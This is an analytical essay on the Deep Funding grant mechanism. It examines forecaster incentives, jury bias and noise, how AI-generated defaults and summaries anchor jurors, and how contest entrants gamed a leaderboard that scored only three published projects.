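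Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, a forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and knows that her rival will say 90%. If she says 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance, but if she says 95%, she wins whenever it happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

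The same thing can happen with a jury's shares. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes a forecaster who is by far the best but cannot win, because one rival forecasts higher than she does and another lower. Suppose the organisers give a prize for the closest prediction on the 10% project above, and three competitors submit 13%, 14% and 15%. The middle one has predicted the expected verdict exactly. With 5 jurors she comes closest only 18% of the time, and the other two split the rest. With 50 jurors she comes closest 52% of the time. On a small panel, she would do better to submit a number just below 13% or just above 15%.

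Competitors have done this in practice. The data-science platform Kaggle runs an annual contest to predict the results of an American college basketball tournament. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explaining that he modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

MacKay's remedy is to pay in proportion to the score, with no threshold or grand prize. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pay each forecaster according to how far he does better or worse than the average of the others, which keeps honesty profitable. Organisers often prefer a single prize, though, because it attracts publicity and means fewer payments. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its one winner by a fixed rule can make honesty strictly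 best in every case, and propose a lottery. With *n* competitors whose scores lie between 0 and 1, each one's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Two competitors with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would have 60% and 40% chances of winning. Keeping competitors honest this way means that better entries are only weakly favored. With 100 entrants, no one's chance can exceed 2%, however good the entry. Holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries finds the best forecaster in the long run, but only if the events are independent. Verdicts from the same juror are not independent, because her leanings affect all of them.

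Whichever of these rules an organiser adopts, an honest competitor reports the verdict he expects. For the 10% project he still says 14.

### Staked markets

In a market, a competitor earns money in proportion to how much he stakes and how far the price was from the payout when he traded. He has no reason to exaggerate because he has no rank to protect. He also gains little from entering many times, whereas on a leaderboard the luckiest of a builder's ten equally good models should finish about 1.5 standard errors ahead of a typical one. In the design of Yeung and colleagues, anyone can exchange one unit of currency for a full set of tokens that together pay out one unit, so ten contradictory bets mostly cancel. Multiple entries seem to have been a practical threat, since GreenPill (2025), a podcast, lists a "White Hat Sybil attack", in which one person poses as many to expose a weakness,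 among the lessons of the pilot. The organisers kept the leaderboard contest running on Pond alongside the market, so its incentives remain.

A trader who knows better than the jury loses money by trading on that knowledge. Suppose a project's considered value is 10%, but the jury will give it 14% and its price already stands at 14. A trader who has read the code sells tokens until the price reaches 10. If the price falls steadily, he receives 12 on average for tokens that will pay out 14. Traders who then buy tokens until the price returns to 14 make a profit. Over repeated rounds, money and therefore influence pass to the traders who predict the jury's errors as well as its knowledge.

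Markets also reward speed. Gasquez warns that time of entry may matter more than a good model, which could keep good modellers away. A trader who arrives when the price is 5 and buys up to 14 makes a good profit, while an equally skilled trader who arrives an hour later has nothing left to correct. A leaderboard with a single deadline would treat both alike. But staggered entries also cause trouble in ranked contests. MacKay was leading his tournament with a few games to go when he made his last forecasts more cautious. He found that they nearly matched the bookmakers' odds, which the runner-up had been submitting all along.

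Gasquez also suspects that someone might manipulate the market at the last minute, because the final prices determine how the grant money is divided. In a pool of $350,000, each extra percentage point on a project's final price is worth $3,500 to the project and its dependencies. The project's owner could rationally lose up to that amount per point by buying its tokens just before trading closes, when other traders have little time to respond. On a leaderboard, the owner would have to win the contest to get the same result.

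John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average choice of all the competitors. A sensible reader ignored his own taste and guessed what the others would guess. In a jury market, an outside panel decides the settlement, so a trader who holds his tokens to the end has to predict the jurors and can ignore other traders. The market becomes more like Keynes's competition if traders plan to sell before settlement, since they then care about the price other traders will pay. The same happens if the jurors can see the market's prices, or a default value taken from a winning model, before they answer, because the traders would then be predicting jurors who were partly copying them.

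## Measuring bias and noise in a jury's verdicts

An organiser can estimate how much bias and noise a jury's verdicts contain before paying any competitor. Most of the work consists of asking jurors a few extra questions and changing details that should not affect their answers. For a contest built on pairwise comparisons, an audit could run as follows:

1. Repeat some questions to the same juror, days apart if possible, so that she can't simply remember her first answer.
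2. Give some pairs to several jurors.
3. Swap the order, so that half the jurors see the wallet on the left and half see it on the right.
4. Reword the question. One group might say which project has been more valuable to Ethereum, and another which project Ethereum would miss more if it disappeared.
5. Vary the default value, and show one group no default at all.
6. Fit the reference weights again with each juror left out in turn, and record how far the shares move.
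7. Put a random sample of pairs through the full procedure that defines considered judgment, and compare the results with the first verdicts.

Repeated questions and shared pairs make it possible to separate noise from juror-specific bias. In the error model, a logged verdict is *c* + *s* + *b* + *e*, and only the noise *e* changes when one juror answers the same question twice. The variance of the difference between her two answers is therefore twice the variance of the noise. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7/√2, or about 0.5, so it typically shifts a juror's answer by a factor of 1.6. When two different jurors answer the same question, their juror-specific biases *b* differ too. If the differences between their answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, bias and noise together have a standard deviation of 1.4/√2, or about 1.0.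 Juror-specific bias then has a standard deviation of √(1.0² − 0.5²), or 0.87, which corresponds to a factor of 2.4.

The shared bias *s* cancels out of both the difference between jurors and the difference between one juror's repeated answers. If every juror overrated famous wallets by a factor of 5, the jurors could still agree perfectly with one another and with themselves. Swapping the order, rewording the question and varying the default reveal the part of the shared bias that comes from presentation, because the projects stay the same and any shift in the answers must come from how they are presented. Only the sample that goes through the considered-judgment procedure can reveal the rest.

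The extra load on jurors is moderate. If 40 jurors answer 20 questions each, with four repeats and eight questions from a common list of 40 pairs, the organiser gets 160 repeated answers and has eight jurors on every common pair. The repeats would let the organiser estimate the size of the noise to within about 6%.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, use "noise" more broadly, for all unwanted variation between judgments that ought to agree. They call it level noise when some judges are harsher than others on average, and pattern noise when judges respond differently to particular cases. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's answers from day to day. In the error model, occasion noise is *e*, while level noise and stable pattern noise make up the variation in *b*.

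Deep Funding's originality question, which asks what share of its credit a project should keep, suits this analysis because each juror answers with a single percentage. Suppose the founder and the researcher each answer it twice for the wallet and twice for the library.

| Juror | Wallet | Library | Juror's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 70%, then 60% | 90%, then 80% | 75% |
| Researcher | 40%, then 30% | 80%, then 70% | 55% |
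| Average of both jurors | 50% | 80% | 65% |

The founder's answers average 10 points above the overall average and the researcher's average 10 points below, which is level noise. With level noise alone, the founder would have given the wallet 60% and the library 90%. The founder's averages are actually 65% and 85%, so the wallet gets 5 points more and the library 5 points less than level noise would produce. The researcher's averages differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction. These differences are pattern noise. Each answer also lies 5 points from that juror's own average for the project, which is occasion noise.

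Squaring these distances gives 100 for level noise, 25 for pattern noise and 25 for occasion noise. The total, 150, is the average squared distance between each of the eight answers and the average for its project. Asking the same two jurors more questions would reduce only the occasion noise, while adding jurors would reduce all three parts. A real audit needs far more than two jurors and a statistical model that allows for the occasion noise left in each juror's average.

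Level noise has to be measured differently when jurors give multipliers. Which project appears first in a pair is arbitrary, so a juror's average logged multiplier means little. Level noise shows up as a difference in scale, such as when one juror says 2 or 3 where another says 20 or 30. The auditor can measure it by comparing the typical size of each juror's multipliers, ignoring which project won.

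### Agreement in the Deep Funding trial

*The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025), an essay by a long-time designer of pairwise voting systems, cites an analysis of Deep Funding's early verdicts in which jurors agreed on which of two projects was more important between 63% and 89% of the time, depending on the projects. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors disagreed about which project was more important 40% of the time. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez found that jurors were unanimous on 58% of the pairs that more than one juror had judged. These figures come from different but overlapping sets of verdicts.

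| Verdicts | Jurors | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 402, December 2024 to March 2025 | 30 | 35 projects that Ethereum depends on directly | 63% agreement, on 60 pairs with two verdicts each |
| 209, same period | 21 | 144 dependencies of those projects | 89% agreement, on 28 pairs with two verdicts each |
| About 650, over nine months | 45 | The trial as a whole | 40% disagreement; median multiplier 5, against 1.8 implied by the fit |
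| 407, the competition's training file | 37 | 47 repositories | 58% unanimity, on 69 pairs with two or more verdicts |

The figures 402 and 407 are easy to confuse, but they come from different sets of jurors and projects. The organisers have also said they were holding further verdicts in reserve.

Two jurors choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% agreement is not far above chance. That rate comes from about 38 of 60 pairs, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 74%. For the 28 pairs of dependencies, agreement was 89%, with a range of 73% to 96%. Agreement rates also understate how reliable one juror is, because either of the two can depart from the majority view. If each juror independently has probability *p* of picking the project that most jurors prefer, two of them agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of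 63% then gives a *p* of about 75%, and 89% gives about 94%.

Those rates depend on the pairs as much as on the jurors. Ethereum's direct dependencies are all important, but the second set ranged from critical libraries to small scripting tools, so many of its comparisons were easy. Disagreement on a close pair matters little if both projects deserve similar amounts. An auditor should therefore report agreement separately for close and distant pairs. Otherwise, a contest could raise its agreement rate by using easier pairs.

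None of these analyses reports results from asking a juror the same question twice, so the 40% disagreement could come from jurors with firm but different values or from jurors who would have answered differently a week later. Niemerg suspects both, since the jurors had no training or tools for an unfamiliar task.

Gasquez looked for contradictions within each juror's answers and found no cycles, in which a juror prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is weak evidence of consistency because the median juror judged only 12 pairs. Twelve pairs drawn at random from the 1,081 possible among 47 repositories would contain a complete triangle (all three pairs among three repositories) less than 2% of the time. A few triangles did exist, and in some of them the multipliers were inconsistent. Gasquez illustrates this with a juror who rates A at 3 times B and B at 2 times C, but A at only 2 times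 C instead of 6.

### Are the multipliers inflated?

Niemerg compares the jurors' median multiplier, 5, with the median ratio between projects in the fitted weights, 1.8. He concludes that jurors overestimate differences by a factor of about 3, partly because they have no reference point for a reasonable multiplier.

Disagreement alone could produce much of that gap. Suppose every juror who compares A with B sincerely says 5, but 72% favour A and 28% favour B, a split that would give 40% disagreement. The average logged verdict is (0.72 − 0.28) × ln 5, or 0.71, so the fitted ratio is about 2.0. The fitted ratio is below 5 because the jurors' opposing answers partly cancel, not because any juror exaggerated.

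If jurors' multipliers are well above the fitted ratios because jurors exaggerate, a scale with worked examples might help. If the cause is disagreement, a scale would make their numbers look more alike without settling which project matters more. An auditor can distinguish the two causes by looking at pairs where several jurors agree on which project matters more. Exaggeration would still leave individual multipliers well above the fitted ratio in those pairs, but disagreement would not. The organiser can also show each juror the shares her answers imply and ask whether she meant them.

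### Leaving one juror out

Some jurors affected the trial's weights much more than others. Gasquez removed one juror at a time from the 407 verdicts in the training file, refit the weights using the competition's method, and measured how much they changed on average.

| Juror removed | Verdicts | Average change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Juror 8 | 17 | 33.5% |
| Juror 13 | 23 | 5.5% |
| Juror 27 | 21 | 4.9% |
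| Juror 28 | 20 | 4.7% |
| Juror 29 | 21 | 4.4% |

Juror 8 gave about 4% of the verdicts and had six times the effect of any other juror. Gasquez attributes this to the extreme variation in that juror's multipliers. The competition's formula, squared error on the logarithms, gives extreme answers especially large influence, so an auditor should repeat the test with Huber loss. If the shares depend heavily on both the formula and one juror, the organisers in effect decided part of the allocation when they chose the formula.

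The uneven distribution of verdicts adds to the problem. Of the 321 different pairs in the file, 252 were judged by only one juror, so no other juror's answer could directly offset an odd one. The six busiest jurors gave 28% of the verdicts. Gasquez also notes that some repositories linked otherwise sparse parts of the comparison network, so a few verdicts on them moved many scores.

Gasquez later extended his analysis to all the available verdicts, including the pairs the organisers had hidden from competitors. In his notes *Deep Funding*, he still lists the disproportionate effect of messy jurors as an open problem, along with comparisons that were "inconsistent, noisy, and low in statistical power". The leave-one-out percentages above cover only the 407 verdicts.

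A large leave-one-out effect shows that the money depended on one person's use of the scale, which is reason enough to ask that juror the same questions again before settling anything. It does not prove that the juror was wrong, since Juror 8 may have understood something the others missed.

### Scale, position and anchors

People often give similar answers to "how much?" questions even when the quantities at stake differ greatly, which psychologists call insensitivity to scale or scope neglect. Buterin's example goes back to an early 1990s survey in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Three groups were told that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at stake, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

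Insensitivity to scale would also explain why a juror might rate A at 3 times B, B at 2 times C and A at only 2 times C. A juror who says "2 or 3 times" to mean "clearly better" will use it for both small and large gaps. An organiser can test for this with a project whose code is spread over several repositories. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* mentions one, Grow the Pie, whose three repositories each failed to qualify separately. One group of jurors could compare a rival with one of these repositories, and another could compare it with all three together. If both groups give the same multiplier, the multipliers don't reflect the size of the work, and a project can gain money by splitting its code.

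Position bias is a tendency to favour whatever appears on one side of the screen. Gasquez found almost none across the whole jury, although a few jurors seemed to prefer one side. He called this weak evidence, and some apparent preferences would arise by chance. If 37 jurors with no side preference each judged 12 pairs, one or two would be expected to pick the same side at least 10 times. Language models may be more biased. When Niemerg had models imitate ten of the most active jurors, the models tended to pick the first option alphabetically and default to round multipliers such as 5.

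Anchoring occurs when a number people see before answering pulls their answers toward it, even when they know it is irrelevant. In Amos Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. The 20-point difference between the estimates was 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

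An organiser can calculate the same rate for a default value. Suppose jurors see a default of 2 or 8 at random for the same pair, and the typical answer is 3 in one group and 6 in the other. In logarithms, the defaults differ by ln 4 and the answers by ln 2, so half of the difference in defaults carried over into the verdicts. The defaults must be assigned at random because a juror who moves towards an informed default may have learned something from it, while a random default carries no information. Some of these defaults will be misleading, so the organiser should keep the test verdicts out of the settlement.

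### What jurors saw in Verdict

Niemerg's interface, Verdict, supplied default values at several points. Each had a sensible purpose, and most of them originated in AI.

Jurors in the GG24 round first chose the three repositories they considered most valuable from a list of 98. Verdict added seven random ones, which the jurors could swap for others. Niemerg wanted the most evidence on the projects that would receive the most money. He sorted the list by estimated value, and one juror noticed that those at the top got disproportionate attention. Other jurors felt anxious because they thought they had to know all 98 to choose well.

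For each comparison, Verdict then showed a short summary of both projects. Niemerg had found that language models described every repository in the same promotional tone, so the summaries did little to distinguish them. To correct this, he gave the model each project's rank in a set of weights by Gasquez, with four examples of how the wording should vary with rank. The summaries became more factual, with figures such as a program's share of Ethereum's users. But their wording also reflected the ranking, so a juror who ignored every recommendation would still read prose matched to each project's expected position. The ranking probably came from AI as well, since Gasquez's main method in the trial was to have nine language models compare the repositories.

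Verdict also showed jurors a recommendation from a model called Nalla-1, with a winner, a multiplier and a brief explanation. Niemerg built the model by turning Gasquez's ranking into a comparison for each pair and instructing a language model to disagree with those comparisons less than 10% of the time. He describes it as a calibration anchor that jurors could accept, argue with or use to sharpen their own reasoning. He also invited other model builders to contribute rival recommendations, but none had done so at the time of writing, so every juror saw the same anchor.

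The pre-filled numbers played the largest role in the questions about dependencies. In the trial, maintainers had to compare important libraries with formatting tools, a task Niemerg calls absurd. He had an AI agent search each repository's code, which cut 13,099 repository-dependency pairs to 5,314. A language model then compared the remaining dependencies, arguing for each side before choosing, and a Huber fit turned its answers into weights. Maintainers saw a table pre-filled with these weights and changed the ones they disagreed with.

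One user called the summaries "the BEST part of the app", and several jurors said they felt more confident comparing projects they barely knew. Several maintainers said the AI had identified their three to five most critical dependencies in nearly every case, though they still corrected it. One argued for more weight on two dependencies because of upcoming Ethereum work that the AI had no information about.

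This praise is evidence that the task became easier, which matters when only about 20 people completed the full set of questions. It is weaker evidence that the verdicts improved, because a clear explanation makes jurors more confident whether or not it is right. A maintainer who corrects four to seven entries in a list of 70 leaves at least 90% of the AI's numbers unchanged. Some of those numbers remain because they are good and others because checking 70 numbers is tedious, and the finished table doesn't show which.

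The dependency weights also set the market's starting prices. Niemerg considers it a useful side effect that the AI model and the juror tool "ended up reinforcing each other", but for an auditor this is the main problem. Traders and maintainers both start from the same AI estimate, so close agreement between the market and the jury would be weak evidence of the quality of either. A competitor could also exploit the shared estimate by submitting weights close to the pre-filled ones. The committee that selects verdicts with strong written reasons offers limited protection, because jurors can reuse the reasons Nalla-1 supplies.

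Jurors could read a factual summary that omits the ranking and record an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, then revise their answer. This would keep most of the benefit of the recommendation, and the difference between the two answers would show how much the AI influenced them. For dependencies, a blank table of 70 rows would drive maintainers away, so the organiser could instead shuffle the weights of a few randomly chosen entries and count how many the maintainers restore.

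### Ready for use, or too noisy?

According to the analysis of the 611 early verdicts (the 402 and the 209 together), pairwise judging was ready for wider use in funding public goods. Jurors with little preparation had agreed at rates well above chance on varied projects, and most of their disagreements were on hard cases. Gasquez examined much of the same trial and concluded that the comparisons were too inconsistent and too few to give stable weights.

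The two sides largely agree that jurors are bad at judging how much better one project is than another. Gasquez found that jurors who chose the same project often differed widely over how much better it was. *The Pairwise Paradigm* recommends asking only which project is better, because an untrained juror's multiplier tends to reflect mood or personality. Its author criticises Verdict for keeping the multipliers and adding a committee to screen them. In the forum discussion of *The Pairwise Paradigm*, a commenter objects that people's preferences do differ in strength, even though people can't judge that strength well. The author agrees, but replies that someone has to clean up the data from a noisy scale, which "hands power back to round administrators".

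Dropping the multiplier also has drawbacks. The organisers kept it because they feared that money would otherwise be spread evenly over all the projects, rewarding anyone who split a project into several repositories. Verdicts that record only which project is better can still produce unequal shares. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning choices into weights, A's weight is 3 times B's if 75% of jurors choose A. But the model treats the share of jurors who choose A as a measure of how much better A is. If all the jurors think A is slightly better, the model gives A an unlimited advantage over B, although each juror would have divided the money almost equally.

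The jury's verdicts may be good enough for choosing between two sets of submitted weights but not for building reference weights. *The Pairwise Paradigm* suggests that one verdict for every ten projects might be enough to choose between submissions. Its rough estimate for building reference weights is ten well-chosen comparisons per project, or about 1,000 for the 98 projects in GG24. Gasquez estimates that more than 3,000 are needed for a relative error of 10%. The organisers had about 200 on those projects when they reported on progress. The market nevertheless settles on reference weights fitted to the verdicts.

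Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, proposes using the jury's verdicts only to choose among complete sets of weights. The organisers would collect these sets from any source, compare each one directly with the jurors' choices and adopt the closest match. Every round would also include a simple baseline, such as weights that an expert could write down in ten minutes. In October 2025, Gasquez wrote that nobody really knew whether elaborate schemes such as Deep Funding would beat that baseline.

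## Testing whether the winning models learned the jury

Entrants in both Deep Funding contests had to explain their methods in public to collect a prize. In 2025, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* made a write-up a condition for sharing the $30,000 prize pool. In 2026, *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* applied the same condition to every prize and offered another $10,000 for the best write-ups. These write-ups describe in detail how competitors tried to predict a jury, but they are self-reports written for a committee that awards money for good ones.

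Almost all the scores in the entrants' accounts come from the public leaderboard, which changes whenever someone uploads a file. The GG24 entrants wrote without knowing their holdout scores. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers would publish the jury's evaluations only when Gitcoin's following round, GG25, ended. The committee had promised to share a review of each entry, but the entrants wrote their accounts before any review.

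### Matching the jury with and without its verdicts

In 2025, Gasquez asked nine language models to compare the 45 projects in the trial and collected 612 comparisons. He turned them into weights with the same formula the organisers applied to the jurors' verdicts. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* reports that this entry led the public leaderboard for most of the contest, although it used none of the verdicts. Adding the verdicts did not improve its score.

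He also found that a contestant could have placed in the top three without considering the software at all, by choosing the 45 weights that best fitted the public verdicts, though he adds that this approach "doesn't generalize at all". The fitted weights include the leanings of whoever happened to judge each pair, such as Juror 8, and they give no value to a project that no juror compared. Another 2025 entrant, Alex, chose this approach deliberately. He writes in the same thread that he wanted the weights most consistent with the verdicts, not "a psychological profile of each juror". His mean squared error was 4.22. If the logarithms are natural, even weights fitted to the verdicts missed a typical verdict by a factor of nearly 8.

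The leaderboard therefore ranked an entry with no information about these jurors close to one that would have had only that information. A high score shows that a model predicts verdicts, but not how it predicts them.

The language models' success is still informative because jurors in the 2025 trial had no AI recommendation to copy. They saw only two projects, a question and a space for a multiplier. The models may have matched the jurors because both knew what the projects do. Both may also overrate famous projects, since language models learn from text written by people who do.

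An auditor should examine a pattern reported in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The entrant i-anasop tested PageRank, which ranks a project highly if many important projects depend on it, and found that it had a slightly negative correlation with the jury's weights (−0.13). Jurors gave high weights to programs for running Ethereum nodes and to technical specifications, which few other projects depend on. They gave only moderate weight to blst, a cryptography library that 26 of the projects use. The entrant concluded that PageRank was the wrong signal and dropped it.

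For predicting verdicts, that was the right decision. But the juror who cut the wallet's multiplier from 20 to 4 did so after learning how many projects used the library. Jurors who underrate libraries they have never heard of would produce the same correlation, and a competitor who matched them would discard the evidence that changed her mind. The jurors may also have been right, because a specification can be essential to Ethereum without any software listing it as a dependency.

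### A leaderboard that counted three projects

The dependency part of the GG24 contest asked entrants to divide the credit for 83 projects among their dependencies, a total of 3,677 shares. For each project, the score adds up the absolute differences between the submitted shares and the jury's. The leaderboard shows the average over the projects it counts. If the jury splits a project's credit equally between two dependencies and a model submits 60% and 40%, the differences add up to 0.20, but 10% of the money goes to the wrong dependency. Half the leaderboard score is therefore the average share of a project's money that a model misallocates.

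About a week before the contest closed, the organisers published the jury's answers, 162 shares in all, for three projects: Prysm, a program for running an Ethereum node; Hardhat, a toolkit for developers; and Checkpointz, a smaller tool. An entrant called Ash calculated the error of an earlier submission on these shares and got almost exactly its leaderboard score. The other 80 projects had never counted towards that score.

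Some competitors had been approaching the same answers by trial and error, with up to three uploads a day. Moving one percentage point of a project's credit from an overrated dependency to an underrated one lowers the score by about 0.0067 if the project counts and leaves it unchanged if it doesn't. With enough uploads, a competitor can learn which projects count and which way to move their shares.

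Omniacs.DAO, a team that had entered several Deep Funding contests, let ChatGPT and Grok choose its strategy, which was this kind of search. The team noticed that only a few projects produced any gains, and it finished at 0.3428. Another entrant improved by 0.013 with 19 uploads in six days. That entrant recalls that some competitors opened several accounts to get more uploads, and that the organisers published the answers to remove that advantage.

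These are some of the public scores that entrants report in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, with the misallocated share worked out from each:

| Submission | Public score | Money misallocated | Had the entrant seen the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every dependency | 1.5435 | 77% | No |
| The jury interface's default values, with the zeros that the rules required | 0.3457 | 17% | No |
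| Ash's model with 22 inputs | 0.3600 | 18% | Yes |
| A formula by an entrant called James | 0.1637 | 8% | No |
| Ash's prompts to language models | 0.0753 | 4% | Yes |
| The published answers, copied | 0.0000 | 0% | Yes |

Once the answers were public, anyone could copy them and get a perfect score of zero. An entrant called bobs uploaded three files with the copied answers, each using a different model to fill in the other 80 projects. All three scored 0.0000, but any two of them allocated 46% to 60% of the money for those 80 projects differently. At most one of them could be close to the jury's allocation there, and the leaderboard scores couldn't show which.

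The same entrant also held back each published project in turn, trained on the other two and predicted the one held back. Before copying any answers, a model built from decision trees misallocated about 6% of the money on the three projects after training on all of them, but 67% on a project it had not seen. That is not much better than giving every dependency an equal share.

### Putting the jury's answers in the prompt

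Ash spent about a month on more than 50 submissions that never scored better than about 0.27, then started again around the time the organisers published the answers. The new model combined 22 inputs, including ratings from language models and how many of a project's files use each dependency. It scored 0.3600, slightly worse than the default values alone. The jury had given 0.02% of Prysm's credit to go-bip39, a library that Prysm uses once, when an operator sets up keys, but the model gave it 7%.

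Ash studied each large error, worked out why the jury might have disagreed, and wrote the explanation into a prompt. The prompt asked a language model to divide a project's credit directly instead of rating each dependency from 1 to 10. Ash calls this method "LLM juror emulation". The score fell from 0.3600 to 0.0753.

The prompt for Prysm contains the jury's published figures as well as explanations. It describes three dependencies as equally important at about 0.20 each and puts go-bip39 at about 0.0002. Ash also chose the language model for each project knowing the jury's answers. One model gave Prysm's top three dependencies 0.154 each, so Ash used another that gave them exactly 0.20. For Checkpointz, Ash went back to the first model, though it had done worse on Prysm, because it was more likely to put 59% on one dependency.

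The language models probably mostly repeated the numbers they had read, although Ash says they arrived at the allocations independently by following the reasoning in the prompts.

Ash had no answers for the other 80 projects, so could not write such a prompt for them. One version of the entry used the 22-input model for those projects, and another added a 25% contribution from prompts that a program wrote from each project's code. Both versions scored 0.0753, because only the three projects for which Ash had the answers counted. The score therefore gives almost no information about how well Ash's method imitates a juror.

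Ash trusts the 22-input model most on the other 80 projects. Its total error on the three projects rose only from 1.089 to 1.127 when Ash held them out one at a time. That is encouraging, but it isn't a fully independent test, because Ash could see the errors on all three projects while building the model.

Ash had also entered the 2025 contest, scoring 6.46 on its hidden verdicts, and concluded that "conservative beat complex". Ash gives no scores for the rival models, and the remark concerns complicated models in general, not models of individual jurors. It fits Gasquez's experience in 2025, when models trained on GitHub statistics generalised poorly from so few verdicts and the only late refinement that helped was blending several sets of weights. Umer Farooq, a GG24 entrant, makes a theoretical case for caution in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, but reports no scores. He argues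 that with 98 projects and a changing jury, a flexible model will mostly fit chance patterns, so he pulls his estimates towards a fixed starting point.

### Did the models learn the default, or was the default right?

Maintainers answered using tables pre-filled with AI-written weights, and many of the GG24 dependency entries started from the same weights. Anas found the pre-filled weights to be the strongest clue and reasoned that most jurors probably edit only a few of them. James's formula starts with the default value and adjusts it for the dependency's popularity and how widely other projects use it.

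Another entrant trained a model to predict only how the jury's answer would differ from the default. A dependency's rank among the default values accounted for 60% of the model's improvement in fit, and other measures taken from the default values accounted for another 17%. The entrant calls the model "essentially a rank-calibrator".

The default values predict the published answers well. On the three projects, their score is 87% of the way from that of equal shares to James's. This may be because jurors left the AI's numbers in place, in which case the models learned an interface setting. Or the AI may have judged the dependencies much as the maintainers would have with a blank table, in which case the models learned something about the software. *Lessons from Building Verdict* reports that the maintainers praised the AI's top picks, which fits the second explanation.

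The published answers suggest that both happened. In each project, between 21% and 43% of the shares are below 0.0001. Few people would type such numbers by hand, so many of them are probably the AI's. The largest shares look more like human work. Prysm's top four are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, which make up 70% of its credit. The maintainers may have set the large shares themselves and left the small ones alone. An auditor can check this by comparing the published answers with the default file, which is also public. If the interface rescales untouched entries in proportion, those entries will have the same ratios to one another in both.

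This comparison would show which numbers the maintainers left alone, but not why. To find out, the organisers can extend the idea of shuffling a few weights into an experiment that randomises the default:

1. In each maintainer's table, pick a few dependencies at random from the middle of the ranking.
2. Multiply the default value by 3 for half of them and divide it by 3 for the other half. Adjust the rest of the table so that the shares still add up to one.
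3. Let the maintainer edit the table as usual.
4. Compare her final shares with the AI's original values, which she never saw for these dependencies.

Each project may have only one participating maintainer, so the organisers should randomise dependencies within a table instead of showing different tables to different people. With six altered entries in each of 83 projects, they would have 498 entries to compare.

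Suppose the organisers triple the AI's values for some dependencies and cut them to a third for others, and the maintainers' answers average 1.2 times the AI's original value in the first group and 0.8 times in the second. The altered defaults differ by a factor of 9 and the answers by a factor of 1.5, so ln 1.5 / ln 9, or 18%, of the change carried over. The maintainers mostly restored numbers they had never seen, which would be strong evidence that those numbers were accurate. If the averages are instead 2.5 and 0.4, 83% carried over, and the maintainers mostly copied the altered defaults. If little of the change carried over but the answers were still far from the AI's original values, the maintainers would be using their own judgment and disagreeing with the AI.

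The altered entries also test the competitors. A model that submits the AI's original values will score well on these entries if maintainers restore those values, and badly if they don't. The test works only if competitors can't find out which entries the organisers altered.

If maintainers restore the AI's values, they agree with the AI without being prompted, but the experiment can't rule out that both are wrong in the same way.

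### Six tests for a winning model

The example of the project that deserves 10% shows what each kind of test can detect. As before, the shared bias is +4 points, leanings have a standard deviation of 3, and noise has a standard deviation of 4. The table gives the expected squared error of four models with panels of five jurors.

| What the model submits | Published verdicts | Same jurors, asked again | New jurors | Considered value |
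|---|---|---|---|---|
| The considered value (10%) | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| The considered value plus shared bias (14%) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 14% plus this panel's leanings | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| The panel's published figure | 0 | 6.4 | 10 | 21 |

The model that copied the published figure has zero error on that figure. When the same jurors answer again, the old noise and the new noise each contribute 16/5 = 3.2, so the model's error rises to 6.4. With new jurors, its predictions also reflect the old panel's leanings, and its error rises to 10. The models' ranking on considered values is the exact reverse of their ranking on published verdicts.

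#### Hold out whole jurors

An ordinary holdout leaves most jurors with verdicts on both sides of the split, so the auditor should remove everything a group of jurors said, refit the model and predict that group's verdicts, then repeat with other groups. If the error is much larger than with a random holdout, the model depends on having data from the individual jurors it predicts. If the error barely changes, the model has learned something that also holds for other jurors, though this may be a bias they share. Gasquez ran both kinds of check in 2025 but doesn't report how the results differed.

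In the dependency contest, a maintainer fills in the table for her own project, so holding out a project usually holds out a juror as well. The entrant whose model corrected the default values reports an average error of 0.0029 per share when random shares were held out and 0.0151 when a whole project was. On the leaderboard's scale, the second figure is about 0.63, which is worse than the 0.35 that the uncorrected default values score. The model had learned how two maintainers edited their tables and applied those patterns to a third who edited hers differently. We can't tell from these data how much of the difference came from the person and how much from the project.

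#### Compare public and holdout scores

A model that has fitted the noise in the published verdicts will do worse on hidden ones. But the hidden verdicts may be harder to predict, so the organisers also need the scores on both sets of an entry that never used verdicts, such as the default values or a set of language-model comparisons.

Suppose such an entry's error rises from 5.0 on the public verdicts to 5.5 on the hidden ones, while the winner's rises from 4.2 to 6.5. The hidden verdicts were harder by about 0.5, and the other 1.8 of the winner's increase is overfitting. If an entry copied the published answers, the organisers should replace them with the model's own predictions for those projects, because copied answers score perfectly however well the model predicts.

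#### Score on a fresh panel

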